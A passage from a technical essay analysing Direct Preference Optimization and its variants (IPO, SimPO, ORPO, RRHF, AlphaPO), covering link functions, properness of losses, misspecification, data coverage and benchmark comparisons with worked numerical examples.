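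The experiment also capped the size of each gradient at 1, which limits the damage from the exponential loss's steep slopes. It didn't include DPO's own loss, whose slope never exceeds 1 in size. Zhou and colleagues call it a toy experiment and say they don't mean to draw firm conclusions from it. It shows that a non-convex loss can train a model without obviously failing.

### Learning the link from the data

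Developers could estimate the link instead of choosing it. Kallus keeps the assumption that choices depend on the difference in a single reward, but allows any increasing link. If the model can represent the ideal policy, the probability of picking A over B is then Ψ(Δ) for some unknown increasing curve Ψ. Econometricians call this a single-index model, because the prompt and responses affect the probability only through one number, the margin Δ. Training has to find both the margins and the curve.

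This can fail if each prompt has only two possible responses. Suppose the margins on two prompts are 1 and 2. If we cubed every margin, these would become 1 and 8, and we could adjust the curve that converts margins to choice probabilities so that the probabilities stayed the same. We couldn't distinguish the two versions with any amount of data.

A third response resolves the ambiguity, because margins must add up. If A is ahead of B by 1 and B is ahead of C by 1, then A is ahead of C by 2. Cubing these margins gives 1, 1 and 8, which don't add up. Kallus proves that when the data can contain enough such trios, with margins of every size in the relevant range, the only transformation that preserves addition is multiplication by a constant, so the choices identify the margins up to scale.

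Kallus's condition resembles solvability, but it can use different trios from different prompts, while solvability needs a nearly continuous range of responses to a single prompt. His condition is therefore much more plausible for a large dataset, but it requires the same link to hold for every prompt.

The scale remains unknown, for the same reason that choices can't identify β. Kallus sets the scale after training by rescaling all the margins until the policy meets his limit on divergence from the reference policy. For a language model, he approximates this rescaling by mixing the trained and reference models' scores for each next token.

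He proposes three training methods. The first alternates between improving the policy and fitting the best increasing curve to the observed choices. The second estimates the choice probability at each margin by averaging the labels of pairs with similar margins. It is designed so that small errors in the estimated curve have only a second-order effect on the policy. The third compares pairs with other pairs, and its practical version uses the loss log(1 + exp(−Δ₁ − Δ₂)), where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the margins of two chosen responses over their rejected partners.

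Kallus tested these methods on simulated raters with the two-part link described above. In the first test, a small network chose among ten actions after training on 1,000 comparisons, and he repeated this 1,000 times. All the methods did well when the link was logistic. As s rose to 1.5, DPO's average reward fell, while the averaging method stayed the best. The alternating method was less accurate but hardly affected by the link. The pairs-of-pairs method also did worse as s rose, which Kallus attributes to the logistic curve in its practical loss.

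In the second test, he trained Qwen3-0.6B on simulated choices between its own responses to 5,000 UltraFeedback prompts, using a separate reward model's scores as the true rewards. The overall pattern was similar, but the pairs-of-pairs method was now the most stable of his three, and the other two were noisy. He ran only four replications and advises reading the results qualitatively. Both tests used simulated raters, so neither measures how far real raters depart from the logistic curve.

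Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, tried the alternating approach on real contests, though without a language model. He starts with ordinary Bradley-Terry ratings, fits an increasing curve to the results, refits the ratings with that curve, and repeats the two fits. On baseball and Premier League football, the learned curve improved predictions when there was little training data. On a season of men's tennis with 457 players, it improved them over a wider range of training sizes.

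His simulations also show that the extra freedom easily leads to overfitting. In most cases, predictions were best after fitting the curve once and got worse with further updates, so he uses cross-validation to decide when to stop. Refitting the ratings is generally a non-convex problem after the first round, so the procedure can get stuck in a local optimum. The fitted curve can also have flat stretches, so it may predict a tie between competitors with different ratings. These problems could be worse in preference training, because language models have far more adjustable parameters than a table of ratings.

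*Sign-SZPO* (2025) does without an estimated link in preference-based reinforcement learning more generally. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) also does without one, defining scores directly from the choice probabilities to rank finished models. One such score is the average probability of beating the other candidates. In the example with rewards of 3, 2 and 0, it is 0.78 for A, 0.69 for B and 0.03 for C. These scores are meaningful whatever the link, but they depend on which candidates are in the comparison, and we can't use them as the rewards in DPO's derivation.

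Learning the link still requires assuming that one curve fits every comparison. Raters may choose almost at random on a hard mathematics question and very consistently on a request for a polite email. Kallus considers letting the curve vary in this way, provided that equal rewards always give even odds. Except in very restricted models, the choices then show only which of two responses has the higher reward. Finding a policy that trades off reward against KL divergence also requires the size of the difference.

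## What the derivation lets a critic check in other losses

DPO has dozens of variants, and most were published with test results that favoured them. Zhou and colleagues open *DPO Unchained* by noting the growing scrutiny of machine-learning research, and offer derivations from axioms as a firmer basis. If each part of a loss follows from a stated assumption, a critic can ask which assumption a new variant drops and what happens as a result.

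Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that conferences should have a "Refutations and Critiques" track for papers that correct earlier ones. A derivation would help expose some of the errors they list. For example, an influential OpenAI paper on summarisation gave a formula for the KL divergence between a model and its "best-of-n" version, which samples n responses and keeps the best. Later studies relied on the formula, but it is only an upper bound. For a model with two equally likely responses and n = 2, it gives 0.19, while the true value is 0.13. Axioms about losses would not have revealed another error they list, in which a new optimiser seemed to beat the standard one because its developers had tuned the standard one badly.

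### IPO and unanimous raters

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) comes from Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They start from a general objective called ΨPO. For a given prompt, the policy should maximise

average of Ψ(p(y over y′)) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy),

where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from a fixed distribution μ of comparison responses, and Ψ is any function that never decreases.

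Suppose Ψ is the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), and raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. Then Ψ(p(y over y′)) equals r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, so ΨPO has the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO.

The log-odds grow without limit as a preference approaches certainty. Raising a choice probability from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to the objective as raising it from 50% to 91%. If raters always pick A over B, the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model is infinite, and the optimal policy never answers B, however large β is. A dataset can show unanimous preferences even when raters disagree. If they pick A 80% of the time and the dataset has three labels for the pair, there is a 51% chance that all three favour A. With only one label per pair, the observed preference is always 100% for one answer.

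Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less affected by this because its reward model usually fails to fit such extreme preferences. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks that accidental protection. Developers can also limit the problem by stopping training early.

IPO instead sets Ψ(q) = q, which can't exceed 1. The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(w(y)/β), where w(y) is the average probability that y beats a response drawn from μ. If raters always pick A over B, and both μ and the reference policy give each response a 50% probability, w is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. The optimal policy answers A 62% of the time when β is 1 and 51% of the time when β is 10, so β controls the policy again.

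To turn this into a loss, we need the margin between any two responses to equal (w(y) − w(y′))/β. Azar and colleagues show that, on average, the rater's choice can stand in for the unknown difference in w. Each comparison supplies two squared errors, one for each order of the responses: (Δ − 1/β)² and Δ². Their sum is, apart from a constant, twice

(Δ − 1/(2β))²,

which is the IPO loss.

As with the squared error considered earlier, the implied link is a straight line. If raters pick A over B with probability p, the best margin is (2p − 1)/(2β), which rearranges to

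p = ½ + βΔ.

With β = 0.1, the best margin for an 80% preference is 3 under IPO and 13.9 under DPO. For a 100% preference it is 5 under IPO and infinite under DPO.

IPO drops both the logistic link and the need for an underlying reward, because its target, w, exists for any choice probabilities, including cyclic ones. But when the choice probabilities among several responses aren't linear in score differences, the margins match differences in w instead of the individual choice probabilities. For Bradley-Terry raters with rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for A, B and C and a uniform μ, the trained policy implies that they pick A over B 70% of the time (the true rate is 73%) and A over C 91% of the time (the true rate is 88%). The ideal policy also depends on μ. With the same preferences, the difference in w between A and B falls from 0.20 to 0.17 if 80% of the comparison responses are C.

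Zhou and colleagues say that their main theorem rules out IPO's actual loss because that loss isn't monotonic. It falls until the margin Δ reaches 1/(2β) and then rises. With β = 1, a correctly ranked pair with a margin of 3 has a loss of 6.25, higher than the 2.25 for a misranked pair with a margin of −1. Their table of variants therefore uses a modified version that stays flat once the margin is large enough.

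This exclusion is a weaker objection to IPO than it sounds. If we write q for ½ + βΔ, the IPO loss is (1 − q)²/β², a squared error whose expected value is lowest at q = p even if q may take any real value. The loss rises again only where q exceeds 1 and is no longer a valid probability. IPO was also designed to hold the policy at a particular distance from the reference when raters are unanimous. The modified version does not do this, because every margin above the threshold then has zero loss.

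Azar and colleagues tested IPO on invented problems with three or four responses, not on language models. In a dataset where A beat B and C, and B beat C, DPO converged on always answering A for every β they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference as β rose. A second example is less convincing. Response D beats each of three others 75% of the time, and A beats B 99% of the time but loses to C and D 75% of the time. They report that DPO favoured A and attribute this to A's 99% win rate against B. But if all pairs are equally common, the exact DPO optimum favours D. The best Bradley-Terry fit matches each response's observed average win rate, so it always ranks responses by that average, which is 75% for D and about 50% for A. The sampled data or incomplete training must have caused the reported result.

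### SimPO and length normalisation

Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen introduced SimPO, or Simple Preference Optimization, in 2024. Write s(y) for log π(y|x) divided by the number of tokens in y. The loss is

−log σ(β s(chosen) − β s(rejected) − γ).

SimPO removes the reference policy, uses the average log-probability per token, and subtracts a target margin γ.

Dividing the log-probability by length helps because long responses have much lower probabilities than short ones. A 100-token response with a probability of 10^−50 has a geometric mean token probability of about 0.32. But these averages don't form a distribution over responses. If one response has a single token and a probability of 0.5, and two others each have two tokens and a probability of 0.25, the three averages are each 0.5 and add up to 1.5. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct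 Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, also point out that the normalised quantity is no longer a probability measure.

Zhou and colleagues justify the average as the number closest to all the token probabilities in KL divergence. This supports using it to summarise a response, but doesn't explain why it can replace π(y|x) in a derivation that relied on the probabilities adding up to one. Using a different Bregman divergence, they also claim to recover a correction by Park and colleagues that adds α times the length to the log-probability. But their lemma lets α differ between responses. For a response of two tokens, α is 0.35 if each token has probability 0.5, and 0.05 if each has probability 0.9. Almost any number can be written in this form if α can vary, so the lemma doesn't yield a correction with one fixed α.

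Length normalisation does have a sound derivation within their framework. Let n(y) be the length of y, and replace the KL penalty with

Σ (1/n(y)) × [π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − π(y) + π_ref(y)].

This is a Bregman divergence, and the policy in it is still a true distribution. When the policy maximises the average reward minus β times this penalty, the reward gap between any two responses equals β times the difference in their log-ratios per token. In the running example, the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose B has two tokens and the other responses have one each. With β = 1, the optimal policy assigns probabilities of 0.840, 0.115 and 0.045. The log-ratios per token are 0.52, −0.48 and −1.48, which differ by 1 from one response to the next, as the rewards do.

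Gorbatovski and colleagues note that SimPO behaves as if it had a uniform reference policy. If the reference gives every token the same probability, its contribution per token is the same for all responses and cancels. The remaining loss is SimPO's without the γ term.

This derivation shows that SimPO assumes a penalty that, for a given log-ratio, is ten times smaller for a response of 1,000 tokens than for one of 100. More awkwardly, it also assumes a reference policy that generates random tokens. The penalty is usually meant to keep the policy near text on which the rewards are trustworthy, and a reference policy that generates random tokens doesn't indicate which text that is. SimPO's formula therefore doesn't keep the policy close to sensible text, though in practice starting from a fine-tuned model and training for a limited time does.

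### Are target margins covered?

Zhou and colleagues say that their framework covers target margins. Their Lemma 5.3 shows that adding a constant to one half of a proper loss leaves it proper, which is correct, because the constant doesn't depend on the stated probability. Applied to the log loss, this produces SimPO's target margin, and their formulas give the link

p(A over B) = σ(z − γ),

where z is the difference in utility. They require only that γ not be negative, which ensures that F(z) + F(−z) never exceeds 1.

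This link is the Rao-Kupper model of ties, which violates bearability, one of Zhou and colleagues' own axioms, unless γ is zero. With γ = 1, F(0) is 0.269, so a rater who sees two identical responses would abstain 46% of the time. Zhou and colleagues could drop bearability, but would then need a new proof that a utility scale exists.

Training on pairs without abstentions leads to a different link. With β = 1 and γ = 1, the best margin for a 60% preference is 0.73, compared with 0.41 under DPO. For 80% it is 2.15 instead of 1.39, and for 99% it is 5.59 instead of 4.60. Equal responses still get a margin of zero. Relative to DPO, weak preferences are exaggerated proportionally more than strong ones, and no change in β would reproduce this effect.

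### ORPO, RRHF and AlphaPO

ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) replaces log-probabilities with log-odds and has no reference policy. It also adds −log π(chosen|x), the loss from supervised fine-tuning, so that developers can do supervised fine-tuning and preference training at once. Zhou and colleagues place ORPO in their framework because it uses odds. The added term is harder to fit in because it is proper for predicting which responses appear as "chosen", whereas the odds term is proper for predicting choices between pairs.

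Suppose A and B are the only possible responses, each one token long, and raters pick A 80% of the time. The fine-tuning term alone would make the policy answer A 80% of the time, and the odds term alone 67%. With equal weights, the best policy answers A 70% of the time and implies an 85% probability that raters pick A, so neither figure matches the raters' 80%.

RRHF, which ranks several responses to a prompt, appears in Zhou and colleagues' table as the limit of a proper loss, the Matushita loss, as its smoothing constant μ goes to zero. In that limit, the loss on a pair with margin Δ is max(0, −Δ). If raters pick A 80% of the time, the expected loss is 0.2Δ for positive margins and −0.8Δ for negative ones, so the best margin is zero. The same is true whenever raters are not unanimous. For every positive μ, the Matushita loss is strictly proper, and its best margin at 80% is 0.75μ. The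 limiting loss is not strictly proper.

AlphaPO replaces log q, where q is the probability of a response, with (1 − q^(−α))/α, which approaches log q as α goes to zero. Zhou and colleagues warn that this can break properness. If we use the negative of this expression as the whole loss, with α = 1 and true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected loss is lowest when the stated probabilities are about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. Adding Σ log q over all responses makes this loss proper, and that sum cancels when we subtract one response's term from another's.

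The same repair works for any score that increases with the response's own probability. Integrating the score gives a convex function, and the sum of these functions over responses generates a Bregman divergence whose reward gaps equal the differences in score. Requiring the penalty to be proper therefore excludes very few losses of this type.

| Loss | What it changes in DPO | Does it stay proper? |
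|---|---|---|
| IPO | Squared error replaces the log loss | Yes, with a straight-line link |
| SimPO | Log-probability per token, no reference policy, target margin | Yes, but not with a logistic link if γ is positive |
| ORPO | Log-odds, no reference policy, added fine-tuning term | Each term does, but their sum predicts neither quantity accurately |
| RRHF | A ranking loss, max(0, −Δ) | No, because the best margin is zero unless raters are unanimous |
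| AlphaPO | A power of the probability replaces its logarithm | Yes, after adding a term that cancels |

### Win rate as a rival principle

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) start with how to judge a finished model instead of how to derive a loss. They want an evaluation that depends only on the prompts, the responses and raters' choices, and they impose two conditions.

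The first condition, preference consistency, covers the simplest case, in which there is one prompt and the model and its competitor each always give the same fixed response. The model's score must then be h(p), where p is the probability that raters prefer its response and h is an increasing function. The second condition, prevalence consistency, requires that if a model behaves like one policy 30% of the time and like another 70% of the time, its score is the same weighted average of their scores. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and of competitors. Since every model is a mixture of fixed responses, the only score that meets both conditions is the average of h(p), which Zhang and Ranganath call the h-win rate. If h(p) = p, this is the ordinary win rate.

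Their theorem is correct, but its result depends mostly on assuming prevalence consistency. A developer can violate that condition without ignoring raters' preferences, for example by scoring an even mixture of two policies higher than either one for the sake of variety, or by looking only at the worst 1% of prompts for the sake of safety.

The choice of h can also change which model scores higher. Suppose one model beats a competitor 70% of the time on every prompt, and another beats the same competitor 99% of the time on half the prompts and 40% on the rest. If h is the identity, the score is the ordinary win rate, and the steady model is slightly ahead (70% against 69.5%). If h is the log-odds, the uneven model scores 2.10 and the steady one 0.85. Apart from the KL penalty, these two choices of h give the ΨPO objectives that correspond to IPO and DPO, so the win-rate principle doesn't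 determine which of the two is preferable.

Zhang and Ranganath also prove that lowering the DPO loss need not raise the win rate. In the running example, suppose raters compare only A and B. A policy that answers A 33% of the time, B 7% and C 60% has the lowest possible DPO loss, 0.582, because the margin between A and B is exactly 1. Yet it beats the reference policy only 39% of the time, since it usually gives the worst answer, C. The reference policy has a loss of 0.693 and a win rate of 50%. The new policy's KL divergence is 0.42, compared with 0 for the reference policy, so it is worse on both parts of the RLHF objective.

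Comparing all the pairs wouldn't solve the whole problem. A policy that always answers A has the highest win rate, 65%, but an infinite DPO loss, while DPO's ideal policy has a win rate of 59%. This difference is partly intentional, because the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model. But Zhang and Ranganath show that the loss and the regularised objective can also rank policies differently before training reaches the optimum. They recommend using win rates instead of the DPO loss to decide when to stop training.

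In their experiments, optimising win rate directly often didn't work better, although by this reasoning it should. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on two preference datasets that they had relabelled with a judge model so that they knew the exact choice probabilities. RLHF fell well short of the win rates that theory predicted. A version that used the judge's exact probabilities instead of a learned reward model did worse than ordinary RLHF at all four values of β on both datasets. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, its win rates over the starting model ranged from 42% to 55%, against 55% to 70% for ordinary RLHF. The amount by which training had reduced the loss was a better predictor of a model's win rate than h, β or the source of the probabilities.

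### Do principled losses train better models?

The best evidence comes from comparisons that tune every loss equally. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses, using at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. They trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion. For ORPO, they moved the fine-tuning term into a separate stage and added a β. The table gives some results for the four losses that use only the difference between two scores. The summaries are of Reddit posts, and ArenaHard is a benchmark of difficult prompts with an AI judge.

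| Loss | Summaries, 3B model | ArenaHard, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 91.2% | 19.0% |
| IPO | 91.4% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | 91.6% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | 90.2% | 20.9% |

With 500 summaries, each win rate in the first column has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so these differences mean little. The ArenaHard confidence intervals, about 2 points either way, also overlap. There is no clear sign that SimPO's target margin and missing reference policy hurt it, or that IPO's protection against unanimous preferences helped.

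The other four losses raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's separately. On ArenaHard, 8B models trained with them scored between 13.5% and 17.3%, below all four in the table. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight losses, so the probability of these four ranking lowest by chance is 1 in 70. The Mistral model showed the same pattern, while the results for the 3B model were mixed.

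DPO's derivation gives a reason to expect some difference here. A reward term that depends only on the prompt can't be estimated from choices, and it cancels only when the loss uses differences between responses' scores. A loss that scores each response separately still requires some value for that term. Gorbatovski and colleagues offer a related hypothesis, that such losses use some of the model's capacity to shift all the scores for a prompt together.

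In their results, ORPO did worse with its added term. Starting from the same kind of fine-tuned 8B model, it had a length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 24.1% without the term and 13.4% with it, compared with 23.4% for DPO. This fits the calculation in which the two terms pull towards different policies, though fine-tuning the model a second time could hurt for other reasons.

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 methods in more than 3,500 training runs, trying three values for each of three settings per method. DPO and IPO were both in the top group, along with simpler reinforcement learning methods. Unlike standard DPO, the version tested collected new preferences during training. The test was also too imprecise to separate methods that perform similarly, because it used 200 prompts per comparison and a judge that was right about 70% of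 the time. If the judge's mistakes are random, a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 4, and each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

Losses can seem to perform very differently when researchers don't tune them. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, using DPO and 19 variants with five random seeds each. DPO solved 49.8% of the test problems. ORPO did best at 53.9%, but no variant was significantly better than DPO after correction for multiple comparisons. SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%.

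Li used default settings, with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 for SimPO. To reach that target margin, the tokens of the chosen response would have to be about 148 times as probable on average as those of the rejected one, so the result is little evidence of how SimPO performs with sensible settings. At 7 billion parameters, with the same β and γ, SimPO came first among the five offline methods tested, scoring 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%. Part of its advantage came from writing answers in the format that the automatic marker expected.

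The lack of a significant winner is also only weak evidence that the variants are equal. DPO's results had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds, so a variant with similar variation would need a lead of roughly 6 points to pass the corrected threshold. Li also found that the random seed had not affected how the training data was shuffled, and 12 of the 20 methods ended with identical losses in all five runs, so the runs were less independent than the test assumes.

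### What a derivation cannot certify

Competing losses can also be derived, so having a derivation doesn't set a loss apart. *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar, 2025) derives SimPO and several other variants from mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, by choosing different priors. SimPO without its margin also follows from the length-weighted penalty above, which doesn't involve mutual information. With enough starting points available, someone who already has a loss can probably find a derivation for it. Such a derivation shows what the loss assumes, but it isn't independent evidence that the loss is good.

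A derivation also can't show that its assumptions are true. Schaeffer and colleagues give an example from research on "model collapse", the prediction that language models will degrade as they train on the output of earlier models. Several prominent papers correctly derived this from the assumption that each new model trains only on its predecessor's output. But developers keep their older data, and when later researchers trained models on a realistic mixture of old and new data, the models degraded little or not at all. The original reasoning contained no mistake, and only experiments with a different assumption showed the problem.

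## Where a trained model departs from the derivation

Even if raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, DPO can produce a different policy from the one in its derivation. The language model may be unable to represent that policy, or the data may include too few of the possible responses to identify it.

### When the model can't represent the ideal policy

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* describes the failure of realisability geometrically. The rewards of all responses to all prompts form one point in a space with one dimension per response. Each setting of the model's parameters also gives a point, through the implicit rewards β log(π/π_ref). With d parameters, these points form a surface of at most d dimensions, and the true rewards usually lie off it. DPO then finds the point on the surface whose choice probabilities are closest to the raters' in KL divergence,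 with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. A different mix of pairs can therefore produce a different policy, even with unlimited data from the same raters.

The paper gives an example with three responses and a model with a single parameter, θ. In our notation, the responses A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 1/3. The model multiplies B's reference probability by exp(θ) and A's by exp(−θ), then rescales all three to sum to one. So it can't make both A and B more likely relative to C. The table gives our calculations for β = 1.

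| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 |
| Best policy of any kind | 67% | 24% | 9% | 0.58 |
| RLHF, using the dial | 66% | 9% | 25% | 0.42 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 48% | 21% | 31% | 0.17 |
| DPO, only B compared with C | 9% | 67% | 24% | −0.15 |

In the last row, DPO turns the dial up because raters prefer B to C, which also makes the best response, A, less likely. Raters prefer A to B, but the policy's implicit rewards put B above A. A few comparisons with A don't prevent this. If A is compared with B as often as with C, DPO turns the dial the wrong way whenever more than about 65% of all comparisons are between B and C, whatever the value of β.

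RLHF can't lower the average reward in this way if its reward model is accurate and it finds the best available policy. The reference policy has a KL penalty of zero, so any policy that scores better on RLHF's objective must have a higher average reward than the reference.

The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each training response. These numbers account for the part of the raters' preferences that the policy can't express. A constraint limits them to changes in reward that would leave the RLHF solution unchanged, at least for small moves away from the reference. In the example, A and B must have the same extra number, while C's can take any value. C's number then accounts for the comparisons with C, and the comparisons between A and B determine the policy. AuxDPO answers A 51% of the time for any mix of pairs that includes some of A with B. This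 is below RLHF's 66% because the two methods agree only when β is large and the policy stays close to the reference.

Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 39.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, after training on UltraFeedback with AuxDPO, and 27.1% after training with DPO. It scored 25.4% before this training. Twelve further comparisons tested whether three models scored the better of two responses higher. AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve, though IPO beat AuxDPO in one. These experiments did not include RLHF, whose solution AuxDPO is supposed to approach.

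The theory may also not explain the gains. As the paper notes, a language model usually has far more parameters than the dataset has responses. The gradients for those responses may then be linearly independent, in which case the constraint forces every extra number to be zero. The practical algorithm only penalises violations of the constraint, so the extra numbers can still be nonzero, but the proof doesn't cover that case. A model with that many parameters might also fit all the training pairs without the extra numbers. Failures of realisability would then affect how it generalises to other responses.

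### Responses that nobody compares

Coverage is the extent to which the data include the responses that a policy might produce. In an earlier example, the raters compared only A and B, so a policy could have the lowest possible DPO loss and still usually give the worst answer, C. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) considers the extreme case, in which the reference policy never answers C. DPO fixes the ratio between the probabilities of A and B but allows any probability for C, and if that probability is positive, the KL penalty is infinite.

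A tiny reference probability is hardly better than zero. Suppose the reference gives A and B almost 50% each and C a probability of 10^−50. A policy that answers C half the time can have a perfect margin between A and B while its KL divergence from the reference is 57.

Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, distinguish global coverage, where the data must cover the responses of every policy the model could become, from partial coverage, where it must cover only those of the optimal policy. They report that DPO and other methods using a fixed dataset need global coverage, while online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage. An online method samples from the current policy, so if the policy starts answering C, the KL penalty reflects the change. They also describe HyPO, a hybrid that keeps DPO's loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh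 samples.

Global coverage is a demanding condition. In one version, no policy may make a response more than some constant number of times as likely as the reference does. If the model can learn to give a response that the reference gives with probability 10^−50, the constant must be close to 10^50, and a guarantee that depends on it is useless. Coverage also doesn't ensure that DPO raises the average reward. In the example with the dial, the constant is only three, yet DPO lowers the average reward.

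These results concern policies that minimise the loss, and training may not reach the bad ones. Gradient descent starts at the reference, and nothing in the loss pushes it towards C. A training step can still change C's probability, even though C appears in no comparison. In the running example, one step on a comparison of A and B lowered it from 0.20 to 0.17. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) states as a theorem that a training step leaves the probability of an uncovered response unchanged, but this holds only for the response's score before rescaling. In a real network, shared parameters can change that score as well. The paper is right that if the best response never appears in a comparison, DPO has no direct evidence that it is good.

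### What the loss converges to

Pan and colleagues also derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions π_w and π_l, the minimiser is proportional to

π_ref(y) × (π_w(y) / π_l(y))^(1/β).

The independence assumption fails in ordinary preference data, because a rater sees two responses and her choice determines which is "chosen". If we draw pairs from the reference policy in the running example, the true minimiser has reward gaps of exactly 1, but the formula gives 0.88 between A and B and 0.87 between B and C.

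The formula does fit the Olmo 3 recipe, which always labels a strong model's response "chosen" and a weak model's "rejected". Suppose the strong model gives answer A 60% of the time, and the weak model and the reference each give it 50% of the time. The ideal policy then gives A 60% of the time with β = 1, matching the strong model, and 98% of the time with β = 0.1. DPO extrapolates the difference between the two models, so the trained policy can outperform the strong model if A is the better answer.

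This limits Pan and colleagues' conclusion that the quality of the chosen responses sets a ceiling on performance. Their argument is most direct when β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference, because the minimiser is then π_w itself. Olmo 3's developers found that imitating the strong responses made their model worse, while training on the contrast between chosen and rejected responses improved it, which is hard to reconcile with a strict ceiling.

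The conclusion still has good experimental support as a rule of thumb. Pan and colleagues used a reward model to rank five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different pairings. When the worst response was always rejected, improving the chosen response from "low" to "best" raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.8% to 36.5%. The win rate varied only between 33.6% and 36.5% when they always chose the best response and changed which one they rejected. Scores on school mathematics moved by less than two points in either series, so the effect may be mainly on conversational quality.

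They also kept the chosen responses fixed and drew the rejected ones from the current policy. The average gradient of log π over a policy's own samples is zero, so the rejected responses contribute almost nothing while βΔ is small, and DPO behaves like supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. The experimental results matched this fairly well, with win rates of 37.6% for this version of DPO and 35.8% for fine-tuning.

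### Chosen responses that become less likely

DPO often makes the chosen responses less probable. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked the log-probabilities of 100 preference pairs during the training of GPT-2 Medium, a small older model. Between the first epoch and the thousandth, the average for the chosen responses fell from −247 to −308, so a typical one became about 10^26 times less likely. The average for the rejected responses fell further, from −259 to −437, so the margin grew and the loss decreased.

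The loss allows this because it fixes only the margin between the two probabilities. *C2-DPO* (2025) points out that infinitely many pairs of probabilities give the same margin, including pairs in which both are close to zero.

Some decline in the chosen responses' log-probability is part of the ideal solution. With pairs drawn from the reference policy as before but β = 0.5, the ideal policy answers A 92% of the time, but the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls by 0.29 because 35% of them are B or C, which beat a worse response or won by chance. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts a stronger argument that the decline is inevitable. If the chosen responses resemble samples from the reference, the average change in their log-probability is the negative of a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. But if they are better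 than typical samples, their probability can rise.

The decline is a problem when the lost probability goes to bad responses. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies that attribute the decline to pairs whose chosen and rejected responses are very similar, and others that found DPO harmed performance in mathematics and reasoning. Few answers to a mathematics problem are correct, so any probability a correct answer loses is likely to go to a wrong one.

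Another explanation is the squeezing effect, in which pushing down an unlikely response moves probability to whatever is already most likely. Suppose the next token has three options with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down the last. A gradient step of size 1 on the scores raises the other two scores in proportion to their probabilities. The first option rises to 96%, but the second falls to 4%. This doesn't happen when a model has a separate score for each whole response, because the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses then share a rescaling term that cancels. In a language model, the two responses have different next-token probabilities once their texts diverge, so the terms no longer cancel.

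The most recent explanation, from Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, is that Z(x) cancels, so nothing in the loss preserves the total probability of the two responses. In their example, the reference model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the only label marks B as preferred to A. Training might lower the probabilities of both A and B, which would make C more likely even though nobody has judged it.

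I think the cancellation explains why the decline is possible but not why it happens. If each response in their example has its own score, a gradient step of size 1 with β = 1 moves the probabilities to 0.23, 0.48 and 0.29. B rises and C falls slightly, even though Z(x) is still missing from the loss. Something else, such as shared parameters, has to lower B's probability.

In their measurements of Llama 3.1 8B, DPO changed the log-probability of most tokens by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the token that fell most in each response typically fell by about 10. A drop of 10 in one token's log-probability makes the whole response 22,000 times less likely. This helps explain how a model can write better answers while the chosen responses become much less likely.

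Im and colleagues propose a penalty that keeps the combined probability of each pair of responses, adjusted for length, near its original value. With this penalty, Llama's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 21.7% to 25.0%. Their abstract describes a relative gain of over 20%, but these figures give 15%. Llama's average change on seven general benchmarks was +3.0 points with the penalty, compared with −3.3 under DPO alone. Results were also better for the two other models they tested with DPO, but mixed when they added the penalty to SimPO.

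The penalty doesn't follow from DPO's derivation. In the running example with β = 1, the ideal policy lowers the combined probability of B and C from 0.50 to 0.22, and the penalty would work against this decrease.

Keeping the probability of chosen responses from falling is a poor goal in itself, because it can do more harm than good. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found that adding a supervised fine-tuning term largely suppresses the decline. But when Im and colleagues added such a term to DPO, Llama's win rate fell from 21.7% to 4.1%.

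### Does DPO match RLHF only with a good reference?

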